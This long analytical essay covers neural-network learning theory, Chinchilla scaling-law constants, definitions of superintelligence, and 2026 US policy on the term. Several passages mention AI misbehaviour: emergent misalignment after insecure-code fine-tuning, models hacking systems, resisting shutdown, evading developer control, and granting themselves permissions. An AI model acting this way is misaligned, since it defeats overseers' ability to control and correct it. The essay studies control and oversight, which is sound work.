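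Gilbert's point about size is stronger. Engineers can often predict what will happen if they double the height of a dam, but when they double the size of a neural network, they can predict only a few quantities. Even Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared training to alchemy in a talk in May 2023. He said that he and his colleagues had built a process that built the network, and that the result was mysterious enough to study for years.

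Steam engines also show that people can control some dangers before they have the full theory. Boilers burst when the pressure gets too high, and inventors had devised safety valves well over a century before Carnot. They didn't need thermodynamics because they knew that pressure caused the accidents and could limit it directly. The corresponding question for an AI system is whether anyone has found a quantity that causes the danger and can be controlled in the same way.

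### Learning mechanics in 2026

More than eight years after Rahimi's talk, Simon and colleagues wrote that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". They nevertheless claim that a theory is emerging, based on five kinds of evidence.

One kind is the exact solution of simplified cases such as deep linear networks. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that these networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into abx. Suppose the correct multiplier is s, a and b start equal and small, and the loss is half the squared error. With very small training steps, the product u = ab grows at the rate 2u(s − u). It grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it approaches s. This takes time roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns a pattern of strength 4 almost four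 times as fast as one of strength 1. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but nobody has a general solution for them.

Theorists also imagine networks with infinitely many units in each layer, much as physicists derive the gas laws by imagining infinitely many particles. Such networks train in one of two ways, depending on how far the designer scales down their output. In the "lazy" case, each weight hardly moves, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In the "rich" case, the weights move a lot and the network develops internal features that suit the data. Real networks behave similarly. In one experiment, a network of 200 units learned to imitate a network of three units. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied it by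 30, the weights barely moved, but the loss fell anyway.

Researchers measured some regularities before anyone could explain them. Suppose the loss is a bowl, ½λθ², where θ is a single weight and λ measures how sharply the bowl curves. A training step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and training should diverge. With η = 0.1, for example, the limit on λ is 20. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when they trained real networks on the whole data set at every step, the sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed near it. Theorists have since worked out why it stops there, and their calculations match experiments closely. They can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

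The most practical result is a method for choosing hyperparameters, the settings, such as step size, that engineers fix before training. The best step size normally changes with the width of the network, and searching for it on a very large network takes a lot of computation. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the starting weights and step sizes so that the best setting stays nearly the same at every width. Engineers can then search on a small network and use the answer on a large one. The mathematics assumes very wide networks, though, and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

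Finally, networks with different designs often end up behaving alike. Image generators with quite different architectures produce almost identical pictures if they start from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that a simple explanation may exist, since the details of each design seem to matter little. Other researchers have reported that the internal workings of language and vision models also become more alike as the models improve, but recent work shows that this finding depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

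Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to make predictions that experiments can check and to cover training, internal representations and final weights together. They also want it to be simple, with clearly stated limits. It should greatly reduce the need to search for good settings, help people design training data, and provide rigorous foundations for work on AI safety. They list ten open problems that they expect the theory to solve within about a decade, including why some learning rules work better than others.

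Critics of the paper are more convinced that such a theory will exist than that it will be useful. So far, they say, researchers have mostly used it to explain what engineers had already found. The transfer of settings from small networks to large ones is an exception, but people could have discovered it by experiment or with a very simple model. They also point out that learning mechanics doesn't try to work out what procedure a particular trained network follows, so nobody could use it to audit one.

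Others conclude from the same record that the missing theory may be mostly about text, since sophisticated theories of training have explained little about large language models. No learning method does better than any other on arbitrary data, so a network's success must depend on some structure in the data. But the learner matters too, because it must be able to use that structure. Simon and colleagues accept that they need a theory of data and treat it as part of their project, but they do not yet have one. The critics' assessment seems fair for now, because the formulas that developers use to plan large training runs come from fitting curves to measurements rather than from theory.

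### A scaling law with numbers

The best-known of these formulas is a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one along with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that they had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The law has the form

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from many smaller training runs.

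The loss, L, measures how well the network predicts the next token of a text. At each point the network gives every possible token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss at that point is −ln p, and L is the average over many points. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. E is the loss that would remain however large the network and its data became, since no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

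With Hoffmann's constants, N^0.3392 is about 4,772, and 406.4 / 4,772 is 0.0852. D^0.2849 is about 2,887, and 410.7 / 2,887 is 0.1423. Adding both to 1.6934 gives a loss of 1.9209. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula to 240 data points and got different constants.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
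| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Loss from limited size, A/Nᵃ | 0.0852 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data, B/Dᵇ | 0.1423 | 0.0752 |
| Total loss, L | 1.9209 | 1.9739 |

The totals differ by only 0.053, or less than 3%, but the two formulas divide the loss differently. Unlimited size and data would lower the loss by another 0.23 with the older constants, but by only 0.16 with the newer ones. E is the nearest thing here to Carnot's limit, but Carnot derived his limit from general principles, while E is an estimate that changed noticeably when somebody repeated the fit.

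The difference also affects how developers should divide training compute between network size and data. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so with fixed compute, a 1% larger network must train on about 1% less data. The extra size lowers the loss by about 0.01 × a × A/Nᵃ, and the lost data raises it by about 0.01 × b × B/Dᵇ. At the best split, these two changes cancel. For Chinchilla's size and data, the 2022 constants give 0.029 for a × A/Nᵃ and 0.041 for b × B/Dᵇ, so a smaller network with more data should have done better. The 2024 constants give 0.028 for both, which means that Chinchilla's 20 tokens per weight was about right.

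This explains why, when Hoffmann's team estimated the best split in three ways, the one that used this formula disagreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) credits Besiroglu's team with reconciling the estimates by fixing problems in the fitting procedure and by not rounding the constants. Even rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the loss due to limited data from 0.142 to 0.163.

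The newer constants are not exact either. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of B at 1,293, more than half of B. Their values of A, B and a don't individually differ significantly from Hoffmann's, but the two sets of constants as a whole clearly do. The 2025 re-examination altered the original analysis in various ways and found that its advice about size and data held up. Work on how to fit such curves continues with *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which concerns the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that quite different models can fit the same data about equally well.

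Both sets of constants are now outdated. They describe one family of networks and one body of text, so they are not a reliable basis for forecasting the loss of a model built in 2026. No one can yet calculate the exponents in advance from the data and the design of the network. Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a good theory of scaling laws would have to solve it.

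### What the loss leaves open

Someone who knew Chinchilla's loss to four decimal places would still not know what the model could do. The loss is an average over many tokens, and an important skill may affect very few of those tokens. Suppose a network needs to find flaws in security software to predict one token in 100,000. If learning to do this raises the probability it gives the right token from 1% to 90%, its loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, and its average loss falls by 0.000045. That is less than a thousandth of the gap between the two formulas, so we could not use either formula to tell whether the network had the skill.

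Two networks with the same average loss can also have different strengths. One may be slightly better at chemistry and the other at French poetry. Developers can test for particular abilities after training, and scores on some tests may follow the loss quite closely. But developers have to choose and run those tests separately, because the scaling law contains only N and D.

The formula is even less useful for predicting a model's goals. A good predictor of text has to predict the writing of both honest people and swindlers, so we can't infer from a low loss which of them a chatbot built on it will resemble. Much of a chatbot's behaviour also comes from later training on instructions and human ratings, which the formula leaves out. Two companies could start with identical networks and train one to refuse dangerous requests and the other to help with them. Jan Betley and colleagues have shown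 that further training a language model only to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Nobody could have predicted this from the size of the network and the amount of data alone.

Loss is therefore a poor counterpart to the pressure in a boiler. It is easy to measure and fairly easy to predict, but a dangerous network and a harmless one may have the same loss. Simon and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They compare their own subject to physics, and they place it farthest from the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals, which they compare to psychology. They place mechanistic interpretability between the two and compare it to biology, because it tries to find the parts of a trained network that carry out particular computations.

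### A theory of learning and a theory of intelligence

Even if learning mechanics succeeds completely, and engineers can calculate in advance how well a network will do on any test, someone will still have to decide which tests measure intelligence and how to weight them. The theory might also not apply to people, or to machines that work differently. It would therefore not be the kind of theory of intelligence that a definition of superintelligence seems to need. Engineers could still use it to predict which proposed machines would meet an existing definition.

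That would help developers with questions of control that arise before and during training. They could estimate how much more capable the next network would be and prepare precautions before building it. They might also learn when a safety test on a small network is evidence about a larger one. At present they can transfer a good step size between networks of different widths and have some idea why this works, but they have no comparable theory of when a finding that one network is honest also holds for another.

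The theory could also help people examine a network from the inside. An overseer who wants to know whether a system is working towards something it isn't permitted to do could look for signs of this in the numbers that pass between the network's layers. Researchers who do this usually assume that each concept corresponds to a particular direction in those numbers, and that only a few parts of the network handle it. If these assumptions fail, a search could miss a dangerous plan. Simon and colleagues hope to work out when such assumptions are true and how training makes them true. They argue that even if AI systems soon develop the theory themselves, some human oversight will still be necessary, and overseers will need a theory that people can understand.

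Learning mechanics is much less useful for restricting a system that already exists. An operator who wants to keep an AI agent out of a company's payroll records has to know which passwords the agent holds and which computers it can reach. A theory of training might help estimate how likely the agent is to try to get in, but the operator doesn't need one to change the passwords.

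## Definitions of superintelligence in words, from Good to government texts

People began to define superintelligent machines decades before anyone had a theory of how networks learn. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most later definitions resemble this one. Good's definition leaves out how the machine works, so people apply it by comparing the machine's abilities with those of the cleverest people.

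### Good's ultraintelligent machine

By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. It could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

The first step, in which the machine designs a better machine, nearly follows from Good's definition. If the machine is the best that human engineers can make, and it is a much better engineer than they are, it should be able to improve on itself. But Good compared the machine with "any man", and nobody designs a computer alone. A machine might outdo each engineer individually and still achieve less than the thousands who built it together, with their laboratories and chip factories. The definition also doesn't settle whether the later steps would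 follow, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote the passage often cut this condition. They also tend to leave out the opening sentence of Good's paper, in which he claimed that human survival depended on building the machine early. By 1998 Good suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

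The condition is an early form of the narrow control question. People could rely on the machine's instructions for controlling it only if it was already honest with them, so they would need some control before they asked. We can see this problem without knowing what intelligence is or how much of it the machine has.

Good defined the machine without using a theory of intelligence, but he thought people would need one to build it. He wrote that the designers would have to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both". He offered a "subassembly theory" of how the brain stores memories and meanings. It modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that brain cells that are repeatedly active together come to work as a unit.

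Nobody has built an ultraintelligent machine, so nobody has strictly tested this claim. Many researchers went on believing something like it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll from a 2006 conference on the fiftieth anniversary of AI, which asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of the 89 who answered, 45 chose either "within the next 100 years or more" or "never".

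In a 2012–2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked experts which research approaches would contribute most to a machine able to do most human jobs. Cognitive science came first, with 48% of respondents, while 42% chose algorithms discovered by studying the brain, 40% artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and about 36% large data sets. Today's language models came mainly from the last three. The brain originally inspired neural networks, but training them on huge quantities of text by gradient descent owes little to what scientists have learned about brains since 1965.

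Good's claim therefore looks wrong for the machines that now beat people at chess, Go and many kinds of mathematics. It could still be defended, because current systems may have gaps that only a better understanding of thought will fill. If Good was wrong, the missing theory is a greater worry for control, because engineers could build the machine before they understood it.

### The loose terms in Bostrom's definition

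In 2014 Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Three of these terms are imprecise. "Greatly" does not fix an amount, so people could disagree about whether a chess program that wins 60% of its games against the world champion greatly exceeds human performance. "Virtually all" allows exceptions without settling how many or which ones. The domains "of interest" depend on who chooses them, and a general, a hospital manager and a poet would choose different ones.

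Suppose two machines each outdo the best people at 190 of 200 intellectual tasks. The first machine's ten exceptions include judging wine and writing limericks, while the second's include telling when people are lying and carrying out a plan that lasts more than a week. An operator would have much less trouble stopping the second machine, even though both score 95%.

A committee could easily make the definition exact by calling a system superintelligent if it matches the best living specialists on 95% of a published list of tasks in a tenth of the time. Another committee could choose 99% and a hundredth, and neither would be wrong. On Carnap's view of explication, the choice should depend on the definition's purpose. An operator who fears that a system will escape would want the list to include finding security flaws and persuading people, but could leave out writing poetry.

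Müller and Bostrom used loose terms in their survey questions. They asked respondents to suppose that a machine already existed that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then to estimate how likely it was that within two years, or within thirty, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". One expert protested that it was impossible to say what a "typical human" was, but agreed to answer after some persuasion. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

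For thirty years, however, the median estimate was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and only 50% among the most cited authors in AI. The two groups may have had different beliefs about the future, or they may have read "greatly" and "most" differently, and the survey results don't show which. Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most".

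### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrates quality superintelligence by contrasting Albert Einstein with a much less able person.

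Nobody needs a theory of intelligence to define speed superintelligence. Take a competent engineer and a list of the intellectual tasks she can do. Give the same tasks to the machine, ask experienced judges to mark all the work without knowing who did it, and time both. The machine is faster by a factor of k if, for every task i,

quality of machine's work on i ≥ quality of engineer's work on i, and machine's time on i ≤ (engineer's time on i)/k.

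Testing a machine against this definition requires a clock and people who can tell good engineering from bad. The speedup factor k that counts as "much faster" is a matter of choice. Bostrom considered factors of 10,000 and a million. At 10,000, the machine would need about three seconds to read a book that takes a person eight hours. At a million, it could do a thousand years of thinking in less than nine hours. Even the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that the idea of superhuman AI rests on mistakes, describes a faster human mind as "the easiest AI mind to imagine".

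Questions about controlling such a machine can be just as definite. If an operator takes ten seconds to notice a problem and press a button, a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours has the equivalent of nearly 28 hours to react. The operator can ask whether an automatic cut-off would be fast enough, and this can be answered without explaining how thought works.

A fast mind would speed up some tasks more than others, because some involve waiting for events in the world. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve hard problems "thinkism", and points out that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading what scientists have already published. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes a similar point with a simulation in which an artificial agent looks for improvements by choosing and testing hypotheses.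 Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one. A speed superintelligence might therefore be far faster than people at writing software but only somewhat faster at developing a vaccine.

The collective form is also fairly easy to test, since people already judge companies and research institutes by what they produce. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued on the blog Windows on Theory that simulating even average people would speed up scientific discovery if there were enough of them and they ran fast enough. The quality form, unlike Barak's argument, requires a machine cleverer than anyone alive, and it is the form that most needs an account of what "cleverer" means.

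### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kelly holds that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. If it were, he argues, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on one scale, and they can't. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but most of its other mental abilities are weaker than ours. Pocket calculators and search engines also outdo us in some respects and not in others. Kelly expects this to continue because designers have to trade abilities against each other, and he concludes that no single system will do everything better than we do.

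François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He held that intelligence is always adapted to a particular situation, and that a brain depends on its body, surroundings and culture. He thought most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a single improved brain could not set off an explosion. Barak agreed that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals great influence over history. But he rejected Chollet's conclusion about progress. He thought progress accelerates because scientists use the results of science, such as computers, to do more science.

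Chollet's argument is a better objection to Good's intelligence explosion than to his definition, because a machine could surpass everyone at everything and still take decades to improve itself. Kelly's objection is to the definition itself, and the invented scores below help to test it. In each row, the human score belongs to whoever is best at that task, so the human column describes four different specialists.

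| Task | Best human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 70 | 90 | 95 |
| Writing software | 60 | 85 | 90 |
| Diagnosing illness | 75 | 92 | 50 |
| Negotiating contracts | 80 | 95 | 40 |

System A beats the best human on every task, so it ranks above the specialists on any weighted sum of the four scores, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. The ranking doesn't depend on how many points of diagnosis are worth one point of theorem-proving. Mathematicians call this relation dominance. Because of it, "smarter than humans" can be meaningful even if Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions.

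For System B, the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, its average is 68.75 and the humans' is 71.25. If theorem-proving and software count double, B gets 76.7 and the humans 69.2. The table gives no basis for choosing between these weightings. Bostrom's definition can't be applied to B either until someone decides which domains are of interest. A software company that cared only about the first two rows could call B superintelligent, but a hospital could not. Legg and Hutter's formal measure would rank B, but only because it fixes the weights in advance.

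Dominance establishes that A exceeds people, but not that it *greatly* exceeds them, because the gap between 70 and 90 on an invented test has no meaning by itself. Judging "greatly" requires units that mean something outside the test, such as hours saved or the proportion of games won. Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If a system had a 99% chance of beating people at each of 500 unrelated tasks, it would have less than a 1% chance of beating them at all 500. This is a good reason to write "virtually all" instead of "all", but someone then has to decide which exceptions matter, which is a way of weighting the tasks.

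Müller and Bostrom wrote that it was unclear whether intelligence could be measured on a single dimension, and partly for that reason they asked about performance in professions. Luuk compares systems only within one field, with equal knowledge and computing power. Each system ranks its hypotheses, experimenters test them, and correct hypotheses earn more points the higher they are ranked. Suppose the first three places are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. A system whose first and third hypotheses pass scores 4/6, or 0.67, while one whose second and third pass scores 3/6, or 0.5. The system with the higher average score over many problems counts as more intelligent. This method separates cleverness from knowledge, which Good and Bostrom did not do, but it doesn't compare intelligence across fields such as chemistry and law.

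Kelly's claim that no system will beat us at everything is a prediction, and he can't consistently make it while holding that the comparison is meaningless. The prediction is reasonable but not very well supported. Designers do face trade-offs when a system's size and cost are fixed, but a larger system could beat people at every task without being the best possible machine for any of them, and it could use a calculator or a chess program where those were better. Kelly also asks why human intelligence could not already be the maximum, but in chess and Go, at least, it plainly was not. He also thought that a mind built to do everything would lose to specialised ones, but general language models have since matched or overtaken many programs built specially for translation.

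### Chalmers's argument without a common scale

The philosopher David Chalmers showed in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that Good's explosion argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. He first stated the argument in ordinary terms, imagining machines more intelligent than the cleverest human, and then machines as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He then restated it for readers who doubted that such distances in intelligence exist.

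In the restated version, G is any mental capacity that makes a system better at building systems with G, in proportion to how much G it has. Skill at designing learning programs might be one example. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, that machine can build another with still more, and so on until something intervenes. Chalmers added that another capacity, H, might increase along with G. H could be scientific ability or skill at breaking into computers, so even people with no interest in G may have reason to care about the result.

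Much of the argument depends on the word "proportionately". If every machine builds a successor with 10% more G, the twenty-fifth successor has almost 11 times (1.1²⁵) as much G as the first machine. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, G never rises by more than about 21% in total. Chalmers did not prove that gains would stay proportional. He also allowed that a disaster might prevent an explosion, or that people or machines might choose to prevent it.

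In Luuk's model, a more intelligent agent's speed advantage has a firm limit. Intelligence is the probability β that an agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, the agent picks a useful one with probability β + (1 − β)r. When r is 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. However rare useful hypotheses become, the first agent can't be more than 0.9/0.1, or nine, times as fast. But this limit comes from the way Luuk set up the model, in which intelligence is a probability that can't exceed 1 and agents choose from hypotheses they already have. A cleverer scientist might think of a hypothesis that nobody else had considered, or a much quicker way to test it.

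Neither argument settles whether there will be an intelligence explosion, but both make it possible to investigate the dispute without a theory of intelligence. Engineers can measure how much each system helps them design the next one, and whether that help is increasing.

### Statements, accords and orders

Campaigners and governments now use the word too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "Significantly" and "essentially" are as loose as Bostrom's "greatly" and "virtually". This looseness does little harm in a petition,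 since people can oppose the clear cases without agreeing about the borderline ones.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page text does not define the term and uses it only in the title, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The companies nevertheless agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have controls that stop models from hacking or otherwise getting into computer systems in unintended ways, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are to check that these measures work.

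The lack of a definition hardly affects these promises, because an auditor can check whether a model broke into a computer without deciding whether the model is superintelligent. A more serious omission, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, is that the accord does not specify a single method of testing. The accord is also voluntary. To judge whether some access was "unintended", an auditor would need a record of what the company had intended.

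On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that does define the term. For now, the term covers exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints, directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" as far as the law allows. The White House wanted a name that conveyed the technology's "true capabilities", MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports.

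That law, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". An email filter that predicts which messages are junk would qualify, and so would the hiring program that Amazon abandoned in 2017. The definition is usable, but it does not require a system to exceed human ability. Strawson's complaint about changing the subject applies much more clearly to this definition than to Carnap, who wanted the new concept to resemble the old one.

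The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reports that the definition should reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier". A definition that followed the frontier would be hard to use in a ban or a safety rule, because a system could stop counting as superintelligent just because a competitor released a better one. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and that only Congress can change the statute.

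The White House does not appear to have published a definition by the 28 November deadline. Trump wrote that day that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, would soon make the term mandatory, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump credited Atkins with liking accuracy in language but did not explain in the post what the term meant.

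The new name has also entered diplomacy. When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks about AI, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). Neither name comes with a definition of superintelligence. Two governments can arrange to warn each other about accidents without one, but they would need an agreed definition to promise each other not to build superintelligence.

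### Bills that define the term

The wording of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would matter a great deal. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison and that the bill has little chance in the present Congress.

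Sanders and Casar have described the subject of their bill in at least two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

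System B in the table exceeds the best humans on two of the four tasks. That is not "most", so the press release's wording would not cover it, but the summary's wording would if theorem-proving and software count as a broad range. The summary's wording might even cover chatbots already on sale, which match people at a great many tasks, particularly since it does not require a system to match the *best* people. Neither version includes Bostrom's "greatly".

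Both versions have a second test, which a system meets if it can disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the United States government. This test avoids the dispute about whether intelligence is one quantity, and it is closer to what the sponsors fear. But it is also hard to apply, because nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government. Inspectors would have to rely on smaller tests, such as whether the system can resist shutdown or break into protected computers.

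An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, also defines artificial superintelligence. According to the summary on Congress Docket, the definition combines superhuman cognitive performance with the ability to operate autonomously for a long time. Good's and Bostrom's definitions do not require this autonomy. If both conditions are necessary, a superhuman system that only answered questions might not count, although its answers could be dangerous if misused.

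### Compute and revenue as substitutes

Legislators who want a definition that is easier to check often use the number of arithmetical operations used to train a system. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. S. 2938 also uses 10²⁶ for "advanced" systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Sanders and Casar's bill would pause the development of systems at or above 10²⁵.

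A developer can estimate the number of operations before training by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then, for a typical language model, by about six. For Chinchilla that is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³, which is far below every threshold. A model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one. Such a figure leaves lawyers much less to argue about than the phrase "most domains". Regulators can also apply it before training starts, when they can still prevent the model from being built.

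But the figure measures the computation that went into a system, not what the system can do. If engineers halved the operations needed for a given ability every year, after four years they could match a 10²⁶-operation system with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. They can also give a small model some of a large model's abilities with relatively few operations by training it on the large model's answers. Sanders and Casar's bill lets the head of a new department adjust the threshold annually to account for changing technology.

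A limit on training compute also does not account for two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Once a company has trained a network, it can run it on faster chips or make ten thousand copies that work together. This might turn an ordinary system into a speed or collective superintelligence without adding any training operations. Revenue is an even less direct measure. It helps spare small firms the cost of compliance, but a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell can do dangerous research. When Sutskever and two colleagues founded the company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence.

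These substitutes are still useful for choosing which systems to examine more closely. California's law, for instance, uses compute to decide which developers it covers, but some of the dangers it lists for them to consider are much more specific, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. These dangers concern what a system does, so a regulator can ask about them for a system of any size.

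Luuk would go further and make permissions the main object of regulation. He defines an agent's control as the set of actions it is allowed and able to carry out, and recommends limiting that set and keeping dangerous knowledge secret. In his simulations, compulsory waits for authorisation greatly reduced the advantage of the most intelligent agents. In one digital setting, for example, an agent with β = 0.9 was 8.6 times as fast as one with β = 0.1 without the waits, and 2.8 times as fast with them. The simulated agents could not bypass the waits, but a real system good enough at finding security flaws might give itself permissions that nobody had granted. A regulator who limits permissions therefore still needs to know how capable the system is.

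## Mathematical definitions and what they prove about control

Verbal definitions of superintelligence usually don't specify which tasks count or how much weight each one gets. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) specifies both in a formula that covers every task a computer could set and gives simple tasks more weight than complicated ones. The formula expresses in mathematics each part of Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Other researchers have since used similarly formal definitions to draw conclusions about control, including that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence.

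### Agents, environments and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. For example, a player might guess how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and may change the guess.

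An agent, written π, is any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. An environment, written μ, is a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation and reward. These definitions don't depend on what happens inside the agent, so a person pressing buttons counts as an agent. Rewards replace instructions because many agents don't understand language, which is also why dog trainers use treats.

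Comparing agents means adding up their rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 every time. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Researchers often deal with this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. At 5% a round, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds away counts for about 0.42. Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to depend on an arbitrary rate, so they admitted only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. An agent's value in an environment is then

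V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

where r₁ is the reward in round 1, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by its probability.

One of their environments is a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom for the first two rounds earns 1/32 and then 1/64, or about 0.05 in all. An agent that climbs in the first round earns nothing, then earns 1/4 for sliding down in the second. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, so it has a lower V here than one that plans two rounds ahead.

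### Weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter included every environment that a computer could simulate, even those with random events such as coin tosses. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Both answers fit the sequence, but 10 is marked correct because its rule is simpler.

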